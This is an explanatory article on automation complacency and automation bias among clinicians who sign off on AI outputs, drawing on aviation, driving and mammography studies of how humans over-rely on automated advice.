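# Automation complacency and responsibility shifting among clinicians who review AI outputs

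## What does a clinician do when signing off on an AI output?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) software to analyse medical images, patient records and recorded conversations. Its output may be a place in a queue, a mark on a scan, a suggested diagnosis or a drafted letter. In most settings, that output does not affect a patient until a doctor or another health professional has reviewed it and signed off on the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why AI does not yet work alone in clinics: medical mistakes can do serious harm, and the law has not settled who is liable when AI makes one.

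Keeping a human in charge protects patients only if clinicians catch a fair share of the software's errors. Research on pilots and drivers gives reason to doubt that they will, since people who supervise reliable automation often miss its rare failures. The supervisor may then be blamed for a system they barely controlled, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. For medicine, this raises the questions of whether clinicians defer to AI too much and whether others blame them for failures they could not reasonably have caught.

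A clinician who signs a radiology report or a clinic note adopts its content as their own professional judgement. The signature doesn't show how they reached that judgement, which could have taken ten minutes of independent study or a two-second glance at the AI's coloured box. How much they can check before signing depends on when the AI output enters the work.

### Four ways of putting AI into the work

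In AI triage, software sorts cases before any clinician has looked at them. In an American emergency department, for example, a chest X-ray joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists (doctors who interpret scans) take their next case. If the software finds signs of an urgent condition, it moves the case up the queue or sends a notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats this software as a separate device type, which its *Product Classification* describes as software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for clinicians chosen in advance. Under the federal regulation, in the text FindLaw carried in January 2025, the device does not mark any location in the image or remove cases from the queue, and the ordinary standard of care stays the default for every case. One such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, checks for fluid around the lung and for air that has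 leaked into the chest cavity. It flags the case as a whole and sends no alert, according to the FDA summary reposted by Innolitics.

With triage software, the radiologist first sees a flag or a place in the queue, then the same complete image they would have seen without the software, all of which they can check. The signature covers the reading of the image, not the order in which cases came up, although a patient whom the software wrongly left unflagged may have waited longer.

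Breast screening researchers also use the word "triage" for letting software dismiss some mammograms (breast X-rays) outright. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists designs in which software dismisses between 19% and 63% of mammograms. No clinician sees those images, so none can catch the software's errors in them. Sorting can also change how radiologists read the images they do see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, warn that radiologists who work through a list with a high proportion of cancers may shift their threshold for suspicion without noticing.

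In reading support, the clinician sees the AI output while interpreting the image. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed the radiologist four mammogram images with the highest AI score for each breast printed underneath, and a coloured prompt marked the suspicious spot wherever a score reached 10 out of 100. A radiologist who sees the image and the AI's assessment together may never form an independent view. Checking a marked spot is easy, but checking the unmarked tissue takes the same full search as reading without AI. The software seems to make that search unnecessary, though the radiologist's signature covers the unmarked tissue as well as the marked spots. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a stricter variant, the "first-reader" approach, in which the software picks out candidates and the radiologist makes the diagnosis from those. The radiologist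 may then never review a tumour that the software misses.

When AI is used as a second reader, the clinician first reads the image alone and reaches a view, then looks again with the AI output. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. A plain name for this is two-pass reading. Some studies of legal liability call it a "double read", which is easily confused with double reading, the practice in many breast screening programmes of having two clinicians read the same case. In two-pass reading, the clinician can compare the AI output with their own earlier view, and signs off on whatever view they hold after the second look.

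When AI is added to double reading, the design determines who checks what. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), a retrospective evaluation on 306,839 mammograms, examined a design in which the software replaces the second reader if its output matches the first reader's decision. If they differ, a second human reads the case. This greatly reduces the reading workload, but no one else reviews a cancer that both the first radiologist and the software miss. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, which kept every human reader. Two readers assessed each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI output. That output could only add recalls. If the readers decided against recalling a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three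 senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious regions marked.

When AI software drafts a consultation note from a recording, a reply to a patient's message or a radiology report, the clinician edits the text and approves it. To check the draft, the clinician has to compare it with the scan, the chart or their own memory of what the patient said. Omissions are harder to notice than false sentences because nothing on the page shows that a symptom, for example, has been left out. The clinician will catch the omission only by remembering the symptom or returning to the source. By signing, the clinician still adopts the whole text as their own, including sentences they would never have written.

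Fluent prose may also make AI output harder to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that assured language may convey more confidence than the output warrants, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Hospitals can also combine AI-sorted worklists with AI help in writing reports. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* followed eight radiologists who used both to report chest X-rays. It measured reporting speed and was not designed to assess diagnostic accuracy, so it cannot show how well the radiologists checked the AI output.

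### Attention and the weighing of advice

Suppose a radiologist misses a small lung tumour on an X-ray that the software had left unmarked. If the radiologist never searched that part of the lung because the software had been right so often before, that would be automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that some failures are missed or noticed late. If the radiologist saw a faint shadow, was unsure about it, and dismissed it because of the software's low score, that would be automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves against other available evidence.

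Complacency means the radiologist never looked at the evidence, whereas automation bias means they saw it but gave it too little weight against the software's advice. The two therefore have to be prevented differently. Telling radiologists how often the software errs on faint shadows might correct how much they rely on its advice, but it will do little about a region nobody looked at.

"Complacency" here means checking less than the software's failures warrant, which is a narrower charge than laziness. If software misses one tumour in ten thousand images, a clinician with a full worklist has some reason to spend their effort elsewhere, and one missed tumour does not prove that they checked too little.

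Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug that a computer recommended. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis on British general practitioners, Goddard (2012) also counts following a false all-clear as an omission error. This matters for imaging, where the software often labels a scan normal instead of just leaving it unflagged.

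*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. This roughly matches bias with errors of commission and complacency with errors of omission. An earlier review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the two as overlapping. It found that automation bias leads to both types of error and also depends partly on attention, since someone who trusts a recommendation may stop looking for evidence against it. Alberdi (2009) is even more sceptical of the complacency label, arguing that complacency often seems the natural explanation for an error made with a computer aid when the cause may lie in how a person decides under uncertainty, given the particular case, their own skill and the design of the tool. Knowing only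 that a clinician missed a tumour is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right.

### How to measure deference

Deference is accepting an AI output in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the output is right. A junior doctor who defers to a correct output helps the patient, so a measure of *harmful* deference has to count only the cases where the clinician would have done better without the AI.

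The usual method is to record the clinician's first judgement, the AI output and the clinician's final judgement for each case. Researchers then select the cases in which the first judgement was correct and the output was wrong. The rate of wrongful switching is the share of these cases in which the clinician changed the answer to match the output. Researchers call a wrongful switch a "negative consultation". In *Automation bias*, a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed counting negative consultations to quantify the bias.

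In a hypothetical example, a radiologist decides whether each of 200 wrist X-rays shows a fracture, first alone and then with an AI output on the screen.

| First judgement | AI output | Cases | Changed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | already matched |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | already matched |

The rate of wrongful switching is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The radiologist also used the software to correct 24 of their own mistakes, so the number of correct readings rose from 160 to 180. A tool can improve overall accuracy and still mislead its user in a fifth of the cases where it could.

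Agreement with the AI is a much poorer guide. By the end, the radiologist's judgement matched the output in 178 of the 200 cases (89%). This is weak evidence of deference, because a radiologist who made no errors and never looked at the output would have matched it in 170 cases (85%), the number the software got right. A high agreement rate reveals less about the person using the AI as the AI becomes more accurate.

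The choice of denominator can change the reported rate just as much. In the invented example, the four wrongful switches are 20% of the cases at risk but 2% of all cases. Goddard asked 26 general practitioners to prescribe for 20 simulated patients each, showed them computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and let them answer again. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all 520 cases, or about 27. But only about 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors' first answers were right about half the time, so wrong advice could have changed a right answer in roughly 79 cases. If all the switches followed wrong advice, the rate among those cases was about a third. This estimate is rough and probably an upper limit, but it shows how "5%" in one study and "30%" in another may describe much the same behaviour.

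People also sometimes change their answers on a second look even without advice, and an unsure doctor may waver back and forth. Goddard prevented participants from rereading the case after the advice appeared, which made the study somewhat less realistic because doctors at work can always reread the notes. Rosbach and colleagues, who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, put two weeks between the unaided and aided rounds. The gap makes the first answer harder to remember, but it also allows for ordinary inconsistency, because the same expert may judge the same slide differently on another day. The clearest way to separate these changes from the AI's effect is to include a comparison group that judges everything twice without AI.

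Estimates such as a percentage of tumour cells call for a finer measure than right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues describe the "weight of advice", which expresses how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Staying at 40% gives 0, and adopting the 60% gives 1. If the pathologist distrusts the software and moves away from its estimate, to 20%, the result is −1. Some researchers prefer a version that always falls between 0 and 1, which divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the AI estimate. This version loses the direction of the move, so moving away to 20% scores 0.33, the same as moving a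 third of the way towards the AI estimate. Neither version measures whether moving was a mistake. Giving about half the weight to the advice of a well-meaning, independent adviser is generally reasonable, so a value of 0.5 can't be taken as a sign of bias without comparing the estimates with the truth.

All of these measures require a first judgement, and of the four clinical arrangements, only two-pass reading routinely produces one. A radiologist with reading support or a doctor approving a draft usually has no earlier answer on file, so a hospital cannot count wrongful switches from its ordinary records. The count also cannot detect complacency in someone who stopped looking before forming a view. To detect it, researchers have to record where people direct their attention and how often they check.

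## What happens to attention when pilots and drivers monitor reliable automation?

Much of the evidence on how often people check automation comes from aviation, but concern about the problem predates that evidence. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the work left to operators in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think people are slow and unreliable, yet they rely on those same people to do the tasks they can't automate, monitor the automation, and take over if it fails.

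Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a motivated person cannot attend for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without practice, and the operators of a very reliable plant get hardly any. A common example is Air France 447, whose pilots had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. Bainbridge concluded that the automation that fails least may need the most spending on training.

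Besides boredom, she raised the problem of how a person can judge the computer's decisions. Engineers often choose a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The person supervising it then can't follow the calculation and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if engineers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to decide when the computer is wrong. A radiologist who reviews software that finds small tumours better than she does is in much the same position.

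### An early test found little harm

*Ironies of Automation* offered an argument but no experiment. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether a reliable aid makes people less alert. Forty paid students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours while sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths. They had to compare altitude labels repeatedly to notice whenever two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs. The researchers warned them that the aid would miss a few, and programmed it to miss two dangerous pairs, the first about fifteen minutes into the session and the second near the end.

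The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aided group would do worse. Both groups missed conflicts only in the last half hour, which suggests that tiredness mattered more than the aid.

The aid did slow students down at first. Aided students took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first conflict it missed, compared with 14 seconds for unaided students. By the second conflict, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a gap that could easily be chance. The early delay did no harm because each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, but it could have been serious in a job that allowed only 20. The students also had a reason to keep scanning the labels, because they had to spot any altitude reading that turned into three Xs without help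 from the aid. They had no other work to do, which is rarely true of a pilot.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people monitor automation while doing other tasks. They ran two experiments with forty people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first in more detail. Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks: keeping a target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervising software that looked after four gauges.

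Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted off centre to signal a malfunction. If the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software reset the gauge within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. A correct key press immediately returned the pointer to the centre. If the participant did nothing, the fault cleared when the ten seconds ran out.

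For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (88%) for some of them and 9 (56%) for the rest. For the other half, the software switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers gave everyone instructions similar to those in many real jobs: concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but remember that the software is not completely reliable and catch whatever it misses.

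In the first ten minutes, the groups did about equally well. In every later block, people with steady software caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions it missed. On average they caught 33%, against 82% for people whose software kept changing. In the last twenty minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched off the software's detection. People who had been using steady software then improved, but they didn't catch up with the other group.

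People whose steady software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes monitored it about as poorly as people whose steady software missed two, with no significant difference between them. That surprised the researchers, though the comparison involved only about a dozen people and could have missed a moderate effect. They had expected steadiness itself to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on how people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it. People have to keep revising that view when the software's performance changes every ten minutes.

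In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and their detection was close to perfect whether or not the software's reliability varied. That fits the radar study, whose students also had little to do except monitor.

The loss of attention was large enough to cancel the benefit of better software. The table applies the average detection rates to the sixteen malfunctions in a ten-minute block. The calculation is rough because it assumes the 33% rate applied equally to both kinds of steady software.

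| Software | Malfunctions the software detects | Malfunctions it misses | Misses the person catches | Total caught, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 88% reliable | 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 14.7 (92%) |
| Always 56% reliable | 9 | 7 | 2.3 | 11.3 (71%) |
| Alternating between the two | 11.5 on average | 4.5 on average | 3.7 | 15.2 (95%) |

A person using the alternating software would have had a slightly better combined result than one using the best steady version, even though the alternating software was worse on average. People can evidently undo much of the benefit of good automation, though that wouldn't be a sensible reason to make software erratic on purpose.

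Real automation fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the software fail just once, and only about half the participants noticed when they had other tasks to do. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

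Reports from real flights also point to competing tasks. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported to a US safety database between 1986 and 1992. The major problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the person. Distraction also preceded the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a landing-gear light while the aircraft lost height. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate, less frequent cause, but people may find it easier to admit to distraction than to over-reliance, so self-reports may understate the latter.

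### Drivers who look and still crash

De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulator of an automated highway, where the car controlled its own speed and steering. The automation failed once, and half the drivers did not take over when they had to.

They may have stopped watching the road, but a later test-track study suggests that watching isn't enough. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, ran three experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

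Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the duty to supervise it, which some drivers had received, did not prevent the crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the object.

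These drivers were checking, by any measure a camera or steering-wheel sensor could provide. That complicates detecting complacency by recording where people look. An eye-tracker can show that a radiologist's gaze landed on a tumour, but not that the radiologist was still treating the decision as their own.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found a milder version of the same pattern. In hands-off Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. When a hazard developed, drivers began to respond later than they did in manual driving and came closer in time to a collision. The effect of automation on when drivers looked was less clear. The timing of their first look at one of the pedestrians differed between manual and automated driving, but only in a version of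 the scene where no hazard developed, and the study treats this result as a possible false positive.

Some drivers stop watching. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study of people who use Tesla's driver assistance, one driver described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car sounded an alert and switched the assistance off. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had also been looking away from the road. We can't tell from interviews and single crashes how often this happens.

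### When the automation gives advice

Most medical AI gives advice rather than acting by itself as an automated car does. The closest aviation research is a series of experiments by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students in a simple flight simulation monitored gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action.

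Students with the aid made omission errors, missing 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following its recommendations about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted them. All the information they needed to avoid both kinds of error was on the screen.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a cockpit simulator and found that they missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. The simulator also produced a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been present.

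Those false memories can make people's own accounts of how carefully they checked unreliable. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will sincerely report having confirmed the warning. A doctor could similarly remember seeing a faint shadow that only the software had reported.

A pilot who shuts down an engine after a doubtful fire warning may be making a reasonable bet rather than showing automation bias. An airliner can usually keep flying with one engine shut down, but an engine fire can destroy it. The students are a clearer case of automation bias because their gauges were always right.

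Adding another person may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

### An explanation based on attention

In the same review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed one explanation for complacency and automation bias. People have limited attention and tend to spend it where they expect it to be useful. When automation has worked well, checking it seems less useful and takes attention away from other tasks, so people shift their attention towards those tasks. They then either stop looking at the underlying information or look at it without taking it in, which does no harm until the automation fails.

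Skipping checks can also reinforce itself, because each time nothing bad seems to follow, people have a little more reason to skip the next check. Noticing a failure interrupts this, at least for a while, but a failure they miss looks like another success, so they check even less.

Eye-movement data give this account some direct support. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers whose aid failed to report a conflict, and found that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. The Volvo drivers fit the other half of the account, since they looked at the object but still did not act in time.

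Personality might also matter, but the evidence is weaker. Researchers developed a twenty-item questionnaire to measure "complacency potential", which included a statement about cash machines saving time. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which forty students took this questionnaire and then did the three simulator tasks. Students with high scores were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at the joystick task, which doesn't fit well with the idea that complacent people move their attention from the automation to their manual work. Complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the complacency questionnaire may largely have been measuring absent-mindedness.

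Other causes lie in the work and the equipment. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. A designer or manager can change all of these without changing the person.

### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers think the term "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, call it a folk model, an everyday idea that has entered science without passing its tests. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

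The US aviation incident database, as quoted by Gawron, defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction in which people assume without good reason that all is well, and so may stop being vigilant. After a crash, an investigator can't observe the self-satisfaction or the assumption, and has to infer both from the fact that the crew missed something. If the investigator then uses complacency to explain the miss, the explanation is circular.

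The label also seems to have spread beyond automation. *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers. The review found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of cases, more than any other factor. Walking beside a railway line has little in common with supervising software in a flight simulator, and the article raises the possibility that "complacency" was just a convenient label.

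The experiments weaken the charge that nothing could disprove complacency. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that a reliable aid would make people miss more, and found that it didn't. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the gap between their groups would widen over time, and it did, but the result could have contradicted them. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a computer model of human performance to reproduce the basic effect, the influence of varying reliability and task complexity, and what happens when people get manual control back from time to time. Behaviour that a model can reproduce in this much detail is more than a label. However, the model doesn't establish that a state of mind called complacency causes the behaviour, and Dekker and Hollnagel themselves proposed studying people's performance and putting less emphasis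 on uncertain states of mind.

Twenty years later, the same two researchers made a broader objection in *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024). They criticise the field for treating people as parts of a work system, and they trace this mechanical way of thinking to Newton and the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie. On this view, better measurements of how often the human "part" fails would not solve the problem.

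Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) raised a different objection by asking how often a person *should* check. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so even someone with a perfect strategy will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To call a person complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than the best strategy required. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki add that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. The simulator's green "OK" light, which stayed on while the software was failing, is a good example of such design.

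The gauge task gives a sense of how hard their question is. An undetected malfunction lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every thirty seconds and recognised every malfunction they saw would catch about a third of them, close to the 33% that people with steady software managed. Looking every twelve seconds would catch about 83%, but would take 30 more looks every ten minutes. Those looks would catch between three and four more malfunctions if the software missed seven in that time, but only one more if it missed two. Each look also takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. Whether the extra looks are worth it depends on how bad it is to miss a malfunction.

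*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention to find the best one. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people using steady, highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost than necessary, according to the model. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Any such result depends on the costs the modeller assigns, and people could reasonably disagree about those costs in a hospital.

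The 1992 report offers good evidence against the idea that people with steady software were simply using their attention well. People with alternating software had the same three tasks and, on average, the same number of malfunctions that the software had missed. They caught far more of these, and the groups did not differ significantly on the manual tasks. If the extra checking barely affected their manual work, people with steady software could have done it too. With about twelve people in each group, a small decline in manual performance might have gone undetected, but only a large one would justify missing two-thirds of the failures.

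The behaviour seems real, and at least in this experiment people checked less than they should have. The critics are right that this isn't evidence of laziness or self-satisfaction, because the participants were following an instruction to concentrate on something else, and the display wrongly showed a green light.

### A clinician with a full worklist

Complacency is most likely when people have competing tasks, when the automation's reliability seems steady and when its failures are rare. Busy clinicians also have competing tasks, but in the simulator all three tasks ran at the same time and a malfunction disappeared after ten seconds, whereas a radiologist can look at an X-ray for as long as they want. The pressure on the radiologist comes from the queue, because another minute on one image leaves a minute less for the next patient. The experiments therefore give a reason to expect less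 checking when the worklist is long, but the students' 33% detection rate in the simulator should not be used to predict how many of the software's errors radiologists will catch.

As far as a clinician can tell, an AI program's reliability is mostly steady. The same version usually gives the same result for the same image. Its accuracy may drop with a new scanner or a different group of patients, but often nothing on the screen shows it. People using the alternating software in the simulator had a chance to notice when it got worse, because it suddenly missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes. A clinician may not see enough failures to notice a change.

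Some kinds of error are much rarer than others. If six in every thousand women who attend breast screening have cancer, and the software misses one cancer in ten, it would miss a cancer about once in every 1,700 mammograms, far less often than any failure in the simulator. False alarms are much more common in screening, so radiologists get regular practice at rejecting them. The monitoring experiments therefore give more reason to worry about tumours that the software leaves unmarked than about healthy tissue that it marks. Software that makes frequent, obvious mistakes, such as a program that keeps getting drug names wrong in draft notes, doesn't meet the condition that failures are rare.

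Clinicians also learn about their mistakes much later than pilots in a simulator do. A missed cancer may be discovered years later, perhaps at another hospital, and the radiologist who missed it may never hear about it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that noticing a failure makes people start checking again, this delay removes one of the main protections against complacency.

Other differences favour the clinician. The participants in the 1992 experiment had ten minutes of practice and could not harm a patient, whereas a radiologist has years of training and a professional duty to read the whole image. Two-pass reading also helps, because the radiologist has to interpret the image before any AI output is available. It helps less if the radiologist hurries through the first reading because they know the software will check the image next.

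## Do radiologists and pathologists follow AI readings that are wrong?

Long before today's AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which spread from the late 1990s and marked spots on mammograms that might be cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave British readers a set of mammograms that included many cancers the software had failed to mark. These readers caught fewer of those cancers than a comparison group who saw no prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) later found that CAD slightly helped weaker readers with easy-to-detect cancers but hindered the best readers with difficult ones. Imaging Technology News (2023) noted that, by the time newer AI tools arrived, several studies had reported that CAD could impair radiologists' performance.

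Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. They labelled the advice as coming from either AI or an experienced radiologist, although people had written all of it. Radiologists thought the advice was worse when it was labelled as AI. Wrong advice still made them less accurate under both labels, so some of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to advice of any kind.

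### Twelve wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on newer tools, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 5 means cancer is very likely. A 3 usually leads to another scan within months, and a 4 or 5 to a biopsy.

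Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the right category. Its experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

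| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time. The inexperienced ones did so for only two or three mammograms out of 12.

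The 60-point gap in the first row presumably combines the accuracy lost to wrong AI suggestions with the accuracy gained from right ones. The study can't separate these effects because Dratsch and colleagues never had the radiologists read without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, the gap includes that difference too.

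*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how beginners do without AI. It tested ten Romanian trainee radiologists with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. Working alone, they chose exactly the same category as a panel of two experts in 46.6% of readings. If Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists would have done about as well alone, the right AI suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by 27. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different images and different standards for a correct answer, but it suggests that much of the 60-point gap could come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones harming.

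The inexperienced radiologists also had some reason to defer. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. Someone with five months' experience isn't foolish to take a suggestion seriously when the previous ten were good.

### Why the error rate matters

Real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The results for the inexperienced group can be turned into an estimate of overall accuracy at any error rate:

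overall accuracy = (share of suggestions that are right × 79.7%) + (share that are wrong × 19.8%)

Overall accuracy is about 62% if 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong and about 77% if 5% are wrong. For the very experienced group, the figures are 71% and 80%. Radiologists with the same tendency to defer can therefore score much higher or lower depending on how many errors the researchers plant.

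The calculation assumes that radiologists follow wrong suggestions equally often however rare they are. The monitoring experiments with pilots and students give some reason to expect more deference when errors are very rare, since people may then check less. But once the software is good, average accuracy is almost no guide to deference. Even if the inexperienced radiologists misread every mammogram with a wrong suggestion, their overall accuracy at a 5% software error rate would still be about 76%.

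Without an unaided reading, we also can't tell whether the AI helped on balance. An inexperienced radiologist who would be right 70% of the time alone benefits if fewer than about 16% of the AI's suggestions are wrong. One who would be right 47% of the time, like the Romanian residents, benefits even if half are wrong.

Good average performance doesn't help the patients who get wrong suggestions. An AI with a 5% error rate would give wrong suggestions on 50 of 1,000 mammograms. The inexperienced group would put about 40 of those in the wrong category, and the very experienced group about 27. Some of these mistakes would make no difference, because categories 1 and 2 both mean a return to routine screening. But a mistake that moves a cancer from category 4 to category 2 could keep a woman from getting the biopsy she needs.

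### Comparing readers with themselves

Newer studies have had the same people read with and without AI, which Dratsch's did not. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's real mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy mammograms it had marked.

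The software, a real product, missed 14 cancers. Experienced readers' median sensitivity on those cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

Contrary to what Dratsch's results would suggest, the readers did better on falsely marked mammograms when they had the AI's help. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that the software had marked, compared with 21% when reading without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when reading alone. Only two did so when they saw the software's three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the other readers. If so, they were still deferring to the software, though in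 this case it helped.

Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women regardless of what the software had marked. Everyone read without AI first, and no comparison group read twice without AI, so the study can't fully rule this out. Eye-tracking offers some evidence that the absence of a mark changed how they searched. On the cancers the software had missed, readers paused their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. That seems a small change to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had caught before. Like the Volvo drivers, some readers may have looked at the right place without acting on what was there.

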